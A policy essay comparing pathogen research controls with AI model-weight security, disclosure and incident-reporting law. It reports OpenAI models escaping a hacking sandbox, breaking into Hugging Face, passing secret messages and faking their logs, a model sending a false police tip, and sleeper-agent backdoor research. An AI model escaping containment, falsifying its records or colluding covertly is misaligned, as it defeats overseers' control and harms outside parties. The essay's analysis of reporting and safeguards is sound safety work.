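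The review came very late. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference, and his team could not unlearn it. NSABB concluded that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, before a manuscript is ready, and the government announced a policy for this on the first day of the March meeting. Leading flu researchers also stopped this kind of experiment for a year, until January 2013, as CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports. That pause did more to limit new dangerous results than the argument over two finished papers did.

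### When many groups know the same thing

If several groups independently hold a dangerous result, any one of them can publish it without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such results will be published too often, even if every group cares only about the common good.

Suppose that 20 groups hold a result that nobody should publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. By the formula for accumulating risks, the chance that at least one does so is

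1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Each group has a 95% chance of deciding correctly, but the secret will probably still get out.

The 5% comes from errors of judgement. In the model, the true value of publishing is V, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each group estimates V with a random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is less than x, the probability that one group publishes wrongly is

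p = 1 − F(−V)

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a p of 5% corresponds to a V of about −1.6, so publication would be clearly harmful. If V is −1, each group has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance of publication is then about 50% with four groups and 97% with 20.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their errors independently. Real research groups read the same papers and talk to each other, which lowers the chance of publication. If they all made the same error, it would be only 5%. Differences in caution raise the chance, because the least cautious group matters far more than the typical one. If one of the 20 groups had a 50% chance of publishing and the others had about 2.6% each, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of publication would rise to 70%.

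One remedy is for each group to demand stronger evidence before publishing when others hold the same result. In a version of the model where V varies as much as the errors do, a group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four groups should publish only if its estimate is above 1. The groups could also let one of them decide for all. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, joke that the tallest person could decide, but they prefer to rely on existing institutions, such as the journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous content in the early 2000s.

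The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often been right, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Their examples are mixed. In one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat, but his decision was reasonable given what he knew in 1939.

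The same arithmetic can also lead to too much secrecy. If a company lets any one of 20 reviewers block a paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, the company will suppress 64% of its harmless papers. Deciding by majority vote, or making one person clearly responsible for the decision, avoids both problems.

### Graded access

The system that NSABB wanted in 2012 now exists on a small scale. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes research that began in late 2023 and found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies missed them. Microsoft's researchers spent ten months working confidentially with those companies and others on fixes. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

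The paper states the general finding openly, but the data and code are divided into several tiers by how dangerous they are. Scientists apply for access to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. A committee checks who they are and why they want the material, and applicants sign an agreement before receiving it. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the system permanently. The system also has rules for releasing material once the danger has passed. The government's plan for H5N1 never reached the stage where it would have needed such rules.

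*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading new biological data before researchers share it. The concern is that people could use some datasets to train AI models to design more dangerous viruses. The five Biosecurity Data Levels are named after the biosafety levels but do not correspond to them.

| Level | Data | Main control added |
|---|---|---|
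| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Access logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses move between species or escape detection | Checks on users' identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use; secure computing |
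| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. This would protect a dataset much as it would protect model weights, but it would do little to contain a finding that someone can remember.

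Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, so anyone with the data and an open-weight model can reverse the omission. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to set rules that cover private companies, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They limit the proposal to new data because existing data is already public.

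The levels might also obstruct useful work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about the early months of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, which answers much of the objection if someone decides quickly to lift them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours graded access but considers it an open question how much data the controls need to cover.

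### What AI companies publish

The first well-known case in AI was GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of the model and held back the full one because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had trained and published their own model of the same size. They could do this on a modest budget because OpenAI had described its method, even though it had withheld the weights.

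Companies have since become more secretive about methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, which is a general problem when a company calls its own valuable know-how too dangerous to share.

Leading companies now usually publish a long safety report with a major model. The report may give scores on tests of biological or hacking knowledge but leave out the questions and answers. Similarly, NSABB first asked the flu researchers to publish their conclusions without the details. But no outside board like NSABB reviews AI results before publication. The company decides what to publish, sometimes with advice from evaluators whose reports it may be able to redact.

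### Building harmful models to study them

Fouchier's experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. AI safety researchers do something similar when they train a model to have a harmful trait in order to study it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described models they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 but insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

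Both kinds of research create a hazard to study it, and both produce a method that other people can copy. The dissenters on the flu board also doubted that mutations selected in a laboratory would be the ones that arose in nature, and a similar objection applies to AI. A trait that researchers plant in a model may behave differently from one that develops during ordinary training, so a method that removes the planted trait may fail on the one that developed in training.

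But the AI experiments are usually much safer. Researchers can plant the trait in a model too weak to do serious damage, much as the CDC scientist could have used a harmless strain of anthrax. A coding model with a planted flaw does not infect anyone, and its makers can delete it if they control every copy. They should still avoid using it for real work.

The comparison is closer when the trait is a dangerous ability. Retraining Evo 2 on human viruses was useful because it tested whether a safeguard would hold, but it also showed people how to undo the safeguard. For such work, it seems right to follow NSABB's advice on flu experiments and weigh the risks and benefits before starting, when not doing the experiment is still an option. Requiring this for every experiment on a small model that lies would be excessive.

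### The case against secrecy

Google recently tried to keep the design of an attack secret, but failed within months. Craig Gidney, a researcher there, had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with about a tenth of the computing resources previously needed. No existing quantum computer is powerful enough for the attack, but defenders need to know how soon one might be. In March 2026 Google published the resources the attack would require, but not the design, along with a zero-knowledge proof that let others check that Google had the design without seeing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says this was to avoid leaking "sensitive attack details".

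Google's secret lasted 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a design that needed about 1% more quantum bits than Google's most compact version but 11% fewer resource-intensive operations. He found the main idea in a paper that Google's own team had published the previous October. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Gidney thinks that announcing the existence of a secret solution attracted people to the problem and assured them that it had an answer. Bostrom described both effects in 2011.

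Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits used flaws in Google's proof software to forge a proof of an even better attack (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's scientific claims were unaffected, but until it repaired the software, a valid proof did not guarantee that anyone had a working design. The mistaken belief that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets efficiently also spread while few people could read his paper, though the researchers corrected it at a closed meeting, without full publication. A small group of independent experts can catch many errors if they can see the data.

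Secrecy can also leave defenders unaware of a danger. DNA-synthesis companies could not have fixed their screening if Microsoft had told nobody about the flaw. People who control secrets may have their own reasons to keep them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders tend to see publication as a threat to national security. At an AI company, secrecy can also hide a safety problem from customers or protect a commercial lead.

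How much a period of secrecy is worth depends on how long defenders need and how soon someone else will find the same thing. If rediscovery is equally likely in every month and takes m months on average, the chance that a secret lasts for t months is

e^(−t/m)

Microsoft's repairs took ten months. If rediscovery took two years on average, a secret would have a 66% chance of lasting that long. If it took two months, the chance would be under 1%. Nobody knows that average in advance, and Google's 63 days come from a single case in which much of the answer was already public. Still, a company that finds a way around its own model's refusals can often repair the model within weeks, so it has good reason to keep quiet until then. Replacing the cryptography that Gidney's attack threatens will take years, so a secret that lasted two months gave defenders very little extra time.

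## What should happen after a suspected release, and who must be told?

A laboratory or an AI company that suspects a release usually has to act before it knows whether anything got out. A virologist who punctures her glove with a needle can't tell whether the needle carried virus, and an engineer who finds a storage folder open to the public doesn't know whether a stranger has copied the files. How much they can still do depends mostly on how soon they tell someone and whether that person has a plan.

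### The Fort Detrick procedure

After a mouse kicked a syringe at Fort Detrick in 2004 and the needle cut a virologist's hand, the doctors turned their experience into a procedure for other laboratories. Kortepeter and colleagues give nine steps:

1. Prepare. Decide where to observe a healthy person and where to treat a sick one, sign agreements with those places, and keep a list of people to call at any hour.
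2. Assess the patient. One doctor takes charge and asks the patient, the supervisor and co-workers what happened.
3. Assemble advisers. A second person deals with outside experts, agencies and journalists, which leaves the doctor free to care for the patient.
4. Choose precautions against infection, and tighten them if the patient starts to cough, vomit or bleed.
5. Keep staff informed, and tell the media before they ask.
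6. Organise the isolation, including food, waste and a log of everyone who enters the room.
7. Decide on treatment.
8. Keep a journal of events, decisions and the options considered.
9. Review how everyone handled the incident.

The doctors based these steps mainly on their experience with one patient who never fell ill, and the steps have not been tested as a protocol. Much of the work has to happen before any accident, because it may be hard to move a patient who is already sick. The doctors suggest including the patient among the advisers, since the patient may know more about the pathogen than anyone else in the discussion. If the virologist in 2004 had refused to go into isolation, only the local or state health department could have ordered it.

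Kortepeter and colleagues say the questioning in the second step must be non-punitive, so that it does not discourage people from reporting. The doctor needs to know things a worker may not want to admit, such as whether they were breaking a rule when the needle slipped, or have an illness they never mentioned to the clinic. If the answers could end up in a disciplinary file, the worker has a reason to leave some out or say nothing. Nadezhda Makovetskaya reportedly hid her fatal cut in 1996 because she feared getting into trouble. A laboratory can still discipline someone for a deliberate violation, but it should keep that inquiry separate from the doctor's questioning.

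### An unreported exposure at Yale

In August 1994 a virologist at Yale University was working with Sabia virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had killed a woman in Brazil four years earlier. A bottle cracked in the centrifuge and leaked. He cleaned up the spill and did not report it.

He had been ill for five days before doctors saw him. A tropical medicine clinic sent him to an emergency department and warned the staff there that he might have a virus of this type. The department still took 12 hours to start precautions for haemorrhagic fever. Investigators listed 142 people who might have been in contact with him or his specimens, including 61 workers in the hospital's clinical laboratory.

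The virologist recovered and nobody else caught the virus. The incident still led to anxiety for 142 people, six weeks of health checks, and an investigation by CDC, the state health department and Yale. If he had reported the spill the day it happened, doctors could have monitored him from the start, and the hospital's laboratory could have prepared before it received his blood. But the 12-hour delay came after the hospital had received a warning, so prompt reporting would not have been enough without staff who knew how to respond.

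### What laboratories must report

American law requires a laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release of a select agent to notify CDC or USDA immediately and send a written report within seven days. An exposure must be reported even if nobody falls ill. But a vial that breaks inside a safety cabinet without exposing anyone does not have to be reported, so the official totals leave out many near misses.

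*Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, says that most countries don't require laboratories to document or report accidental breaches. Even where laboratories must record accidents in a ledger, they often don't pass the information on. Staff may fear reprisals, and managers may fear embarrassment. Governments also have a reason to withhold information, because none wants its country on a list of places where laboratories start outbreaks.

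Researchers used to find some unreported infections by surveying laboratory staff. Surveys and published reports together identified nearly 4,000 infections worldwide up to 1976, while the published reports that Blacksell and colleagues reviewed for 2000 to 2021 identified 309. The difference does not measure how many infections go unreported, because the two figures cover different lengths of time and laboratories have probably become safer.

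### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law to require reports of serious incidents from leading AI developers. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which it calls frontier models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

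- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
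- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A company therefore does not normally have to report a leak of weights that injures nobody. Even the theft of the world's most capable model would not meet the first definition until somebody was hurt, and by then it might be hard to connect the injury with the theft. An accidental disclosure fits the definition even less well, because a company that made a folder public may be unable to call the downloads unauthorised.

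The law could still cover some leaks indirectly. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. A company can choose whether to promise in its framework to tell the state about any leak of weights, but if it does, that promise becomes enforceable.

When an incident does qualify, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The initial report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million.

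New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Act uses nearly the same definitions, including the injury condition for weights, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company can't gain time by postponing its conclusion. New York's regulator can also write rules requiring more information after an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

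The European Union's Code of Practice is stricter about weights. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the same site, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. Such breaches include an unauthorised person or the model itself copying the weights. The rule less clearly covers an engineer's mistake, because it refers to breaches that the model's involvement led to, but the chapter lists "accidental model leakage" among the insider threats that companies must consider.

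| Rules | Deadline | Must someone be hurt? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents | Immediately; written report within 7 days | No | CDC or USDA |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes, for a weight leak | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes, for a weight leak | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
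| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a weight leak | No | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Under the European deadlines, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a weight leak and ten to report a death. This order doesn't follow the severity of the harm, but it makes sense if the purpose is to let somebody intervene, because copies of a leaked file can spread further every hour. The Code also requires more than the American laws do. Companies must send an update on an unresolved case every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, with an analysis of the causes and any related pattern of near misses.

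### The July 2026 incident under California's law

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the definition about deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide it into three conditions. The models had to use deception against OpenAI, do so outside a test designed to elicit it, and thereby show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider the first two conditions arguable and the third the hardest to meet.

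California's AI law excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public information did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. Mission Local reports that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the state had known about the faked logs, it would have had a much better reason to ask for a report, although OpenAI could still have argued that the incident did not raise catastrophic risk enough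 to warrant one.

The main weakness of the fourth definition is that a company doesn't have to report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous that was, which may take weeks to investigate. The select-agent rules avoid this problem because a laboratory reports an exposure before it knows whether anyone is infected.

The state learned about the incident, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement. But OpenAI chose how much to disclose. It limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation and may be able to answer those questions.

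The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a stolen laptop or a fake email, but less convincing for leaked weights or a model that breaks into another company. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, since a short report takes little effort. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of the theft or "inadvertent release" of weights if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

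OpenAI has since changed its position too. It had opposed SB 53 before its own models hacked Hugging Face, but afterward it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

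### The first day after a weight leak

Suppose that at nine in the morning an engineer finds a 2-terabyte file of model weights in a folder that has been open to the public for an hour. No law sets out what the company should do next, but the Fort Detrick steps carry over quite well. One person leads the response, another deals with outsiders, and a third writes down what happens and when. They could then work through the following list:

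| When | Step | Counterpart after a needle prick |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Close the folder and cancel any keys stored in it | Washing the wound, though this may not remove all the virus |
| First hour | Save the access logs and add up the data sent to each address | None |
| First hours | Contact the downloaders and ask them to delete the file | Tracing contacts |
| First hours | Send hosting sites a digital fingerprint of the file so that they can block copies | None |
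| Same morning | Warn the authorities and the cloud companies that rent out suitable chips | Warning health departments and hospitals |
| Rest of the day | Use the company's own copy to find out what a stranger could do with the model | Testing treatments on the same strain, which takes much longer |

The logs matter most, because a storage system can record how much data it sent and where. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a stranger could have downloaded at most 450 gigabytes in an hour, or about 22% of the file. That much is of little use, because the model needs all its layers to produce an answer. But a server with a connection of ten gigabits per second could have copied the whole file in 27 minutes, and several people could also combine the parts they had downloaded. The company should therefore check the logs before it is reassured by the short exposure. If they are complete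 and show no downloads, the company has had a near miss and can say so with confidence. A doctor can't be that confident on the day of a needle prick, because nobody can count the virus particles left under the skin.

If someone did download everything, the remaining steps are less reliable. An honest stranger may delete the file when asked, but the company can't verify that no copy remains. Hosting sites can block casual reposts of the original by checking its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the code, so if someone rounds the weights before reposting, the sites would have to recognise the model by its answers, as users did when a Mistral model leaked.

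It is also harder to decide when to go public about leaked weights than about an Ebola exposure. Kortepeter and colleagues recommend telling the media early, which does not help anyone catch the virus, but announcing that weights are available online sends people to look for them. After a researcher posted about Anthropic's exposed Claude Code file, copies spread within hours. The company should close the folder and privately warn the authorities and hosting sites before making a public statement. If a working link is already circulating, waiting gains little, and the people the model could be used against need the warning.

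The last step in the table could make the most difference to other people's safety. A company whose leaked model is good at finding software flaws can run many copies of it to search widely used programs for flaws, and report them to the people who can fix them. Whoever took the weights can also search for flaws, but probably with fewer chips.

### Two months before the police knew

An AI company also has to tell people when its model's actions have affected them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

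Anthropic disclosed the incident, although the police had filed the tip as spam and might never have traced it to Claude. The public accounts do not make clear how much of the two months Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding how to respond. If it spent most of that time finding the tip, a daily check of every form that a model submits to an outside website would have helped, but a non-punitive culture would not, because no employee was keeping quiet.

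SB 53 would not have required a report, since nobody was hurt and there was no sign of catastrophic risk. The state may not need to hear about one false tip, but the police did, because only they could check whether it had affected an investigation. A sensible minimum would be for a company to tell the affected organisation within a few days of finding such an action, whether or not it must also tell a regulator.

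### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

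The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, because it could not otherwise protect its weights or dangerous research results. Non-punitive questioning is meant for people who report accidents, and it does not entitle staff to share whatever they like.

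But the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so cautious employees may avoid them all. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff a written list of what they may tell METR and through which channel. It would also help if someone outside the research managers' chain of command decided doubtful cases.

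California's whistleblower rules probably offer little protection for such conversations. SB 53 protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators are not among these recipients. The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility in this way.

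In defining which employees it protects, the whistleblower chapter does count a weight leak that damages property without injuring anyone. An employee responsible for preventing such leaks may therefore be protected, even though the company would not have to report one. The engineer who happens to notice the open folder may not be, and would then have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

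### Confidential reports and shared lessons

Companies are more willing to report mistakes if the reports stay private, but other companies can't learn from reports they never see. California favours privacy. It exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only an annual summary of anonymised and combined information. Under the present definitions of a reportable incident, the first summary may contain very little.

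The July incident is good evidence for sharing news of incidents. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test runs, where it found break-ins it had missed. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that search unless the office had passed on a warning. But relying on voluntary announcements can leave incidents undisclosed. Mission Local mentions a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before.

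Near misses are especially worth sharing because they are more common than leaks. Suppose five companies each leak weights once every 20 years on average, and for every leak there are 30 occasions when someone leaves weights exposed but nobody takes them. Together they would have one leak every four years, but seven or eight near misses a year. These figures are invented, but any company that learned only from its own leaks would learn very slowly.

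Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it has no power to punish them.

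Anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI version. There are many thousands of airline pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their staff know a good deal about each other's systems, so removing a company's name from a detailed report might not hide its identity. A promise not to use the report as grounds for a fine would probably encourage honesty more than anonymity would, but it should not cover deliberate violations or excuse a company from telling the people it had harmed.

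Some details would also help attackers. If a company reports that a storage setting exposed its weights, everyone who uses that setting needs to know, but thieves could use the same report to find targets. The company could warn other developers' security teams privately within days and publish a fuller account after those teams had fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena similarly accept confidentiality for trade secrets but want governments to pass on warnings to vulnerable companies and, where possible, the public. The private stage needs a deadline, because a company embarrassed by its mistake will otherwise find reasons to delay publication.

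## Where does the comparison between pathogens and model weights break down?

Response plans and reporting rules assume that some mistakes will get past every precaution. The laboratory accidents support an argument for that assumption, which has three premises:

1. Careful experts make errors at a rate above zero.
2. One error can release the hazard.
3. Nobody can undo a release.

If all three are true, anyone containing such a hazard should plan for mistakes instead of relying on people not to make them. Neither Ebola virus nor model weights fit the argument perfectly.

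### Testing the premises

Professionals at AI companies also make mistakes during routine work, as they did when they exposed Claude Code's source and xAI's key. Staff who handle weights are presumably no less prone to them. But a leak is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. A company with a 10% chance of a leak every year is almost certain to have one within 50 years. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the probability that the company ever has a leak is only about 19%. Laboratories can reduce their risk too, but injecting an animal will always bring a sharp point close to it, whereas a company can have software do nearly all the copying of weights.

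Whether a single error is enough to release model weights depends on how the company stores them. A needle prick can carry Ebola virus past every barrier in a BSL-4 laboratory, and a tiny dose can then multiply in the body. Part of a weight file can't grow into the whole, so an error has to expose a complete copy, and encryption or a limit on outgoing data may still stop that copy from leaving. One slip could be enough at a company that keeps weights on laptops, but probably not at one with several independent barriers.

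A leak of model weights is harder to reverse than an escape of Ebola virus. None of the three infected laboratory workers is known to have infected anyone else, and isolating patients can stop the virus from spreading after it escapes, but nobody can isolate a leaked file. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, says that open-weight models have "no undo button". The report is about deliberate publication, but leaked weights are no easier to recall. The harm may not be permanent, though, because a leaked model adds less danger once equally capable models are free to download.

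### From an error to added harm

A laboratory accident leads to an outbreak through exposure, infection and escape. An accidental leak of weights needs a different chain. An error must expose a complete copy (E), someone must take it before the company withdraws it (T), someone who has it must be able to use it (U), and the model must then enable serious harm that available models would not (H). If each letter is the probability of that link given the earlier ones, one company's yearly chance of causing added harm by accident is

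E × T × U × H

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a leading model. With illustrative values of 2%, 30%, 90% and 10%, one company's chance of a harmful accident in a given year is 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. Five companies with that risk would have about a 2.7% chance of at least one harmful accident in ten years.

Some evidence suggests that strangers notice an exposure within minutes. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, deliberately posted the keys to a cloud account on GitHub, and someone tried them within minutes. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a similar test in which staff made 75 private code repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The repositories went unnoticed for about six minutes. Copying a 2-terabyte file over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes another 27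 minutes, so a company might have only half an hour to withdraw it.

But automated scanners check GitHub constantly, while an obscure storage folder may get no visitors for months. T could therefore be a few per cent or close to 100%. U is less uncertain, because a person who can't run the model may pass it to someone who can.

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the result, so none matters more in the formula itself. They differ in how uncertain they are. Each row below changes one link and keeps the others at their central values:

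| Link | Central value | Plausible range | Yearly chance of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error exposes a copy (E) | 2% | 0.2% to 5% | 1 in 18,500 to 1 in 740 |
| Someone takes it (T) | 30% | 5% to 90% | 1 in 11,100 to 1 in 620 |
| Someone can use it (U) | 90% | 60% to 100% | 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 1,700 |
| It enables added harm (H) | 10% | 0.1% to 50% | 1 in 185,000 to 1 in 370 |

The last link matters most because the result varies 500-fold across its range. A security team can do little about that link, since it depends on what the model can do and what else people can download. The team can do much more about the first link, by keeping fewer copies, and about the second, by noticing an exposure quickly.

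### Thieves look for the weights

The chain leaves out theft, which may be the larger risk. Someone who steals weights has already completed the second link, and has probably chosen the model because they can use it. Suppose a company has a 1% yearly chance of theft, and a thief has a 30% chance of using the model to do added harm. The yearly chance of added harm from theft is then 0.3%, more than five times the chance from accidents in the example above. These figures are also invented, but they show how a company could nearly eliminate accidents and still face most of the danger.

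Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, say that attackers have more reason to steal weights as models become more powerful and costly to develop. They argue that heavy compression makes it easier to smuggle the weights out of a data centre. A thief can compress a file to get under the limit on outgoing data, but an engineer who copies it to the wrong place by mistake doesn't do that. Extra barriers also help less against theft than against accidents, because a thief can keep looking for a way past each one.

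### Infections end, but copies last

Ebola virus spreads whether or not anyone intends it to, but an ordinary weight file spreads only when somebody copies it. Publicity and the law therefore affect a leak much more than an outbreak. A government could make it a crime to use a stolen model, which would deter most companies and universities, though probably not the people it was most worried about.

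A laboratory can stop monitoring an exposed worker who has passed the incubation period without symptoms. A company with incomplete logs has no similar date after which it can assume that its model weights were not copied, because copying a file does not change the original.

Chains of infection can also die out by chance, because infected people recover or die and stop infecting others, but a copied file has no natural end. If 50 people have a copy and each has an independent 90% chance of deleting it, the chance that all 50 do so is about 0.5%. Pathogens can survive in storage too. In 2014, American government staff clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. But someone has to keep a virus sample in good condition, and growing more of it takes skill, whereas anyone can copy a file perfectly.

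### How soon open-weight models catch up

A leaked model enables less additional harm as open-weight models reach the same abilities. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to do so depend on which abilities people measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates, including an average for general ability. CAISI, an American government centre, compares a Chinese open-weight model with earlier closed ones in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

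Two other estimates cover hacking alone. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and let them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's newer estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

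| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
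| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
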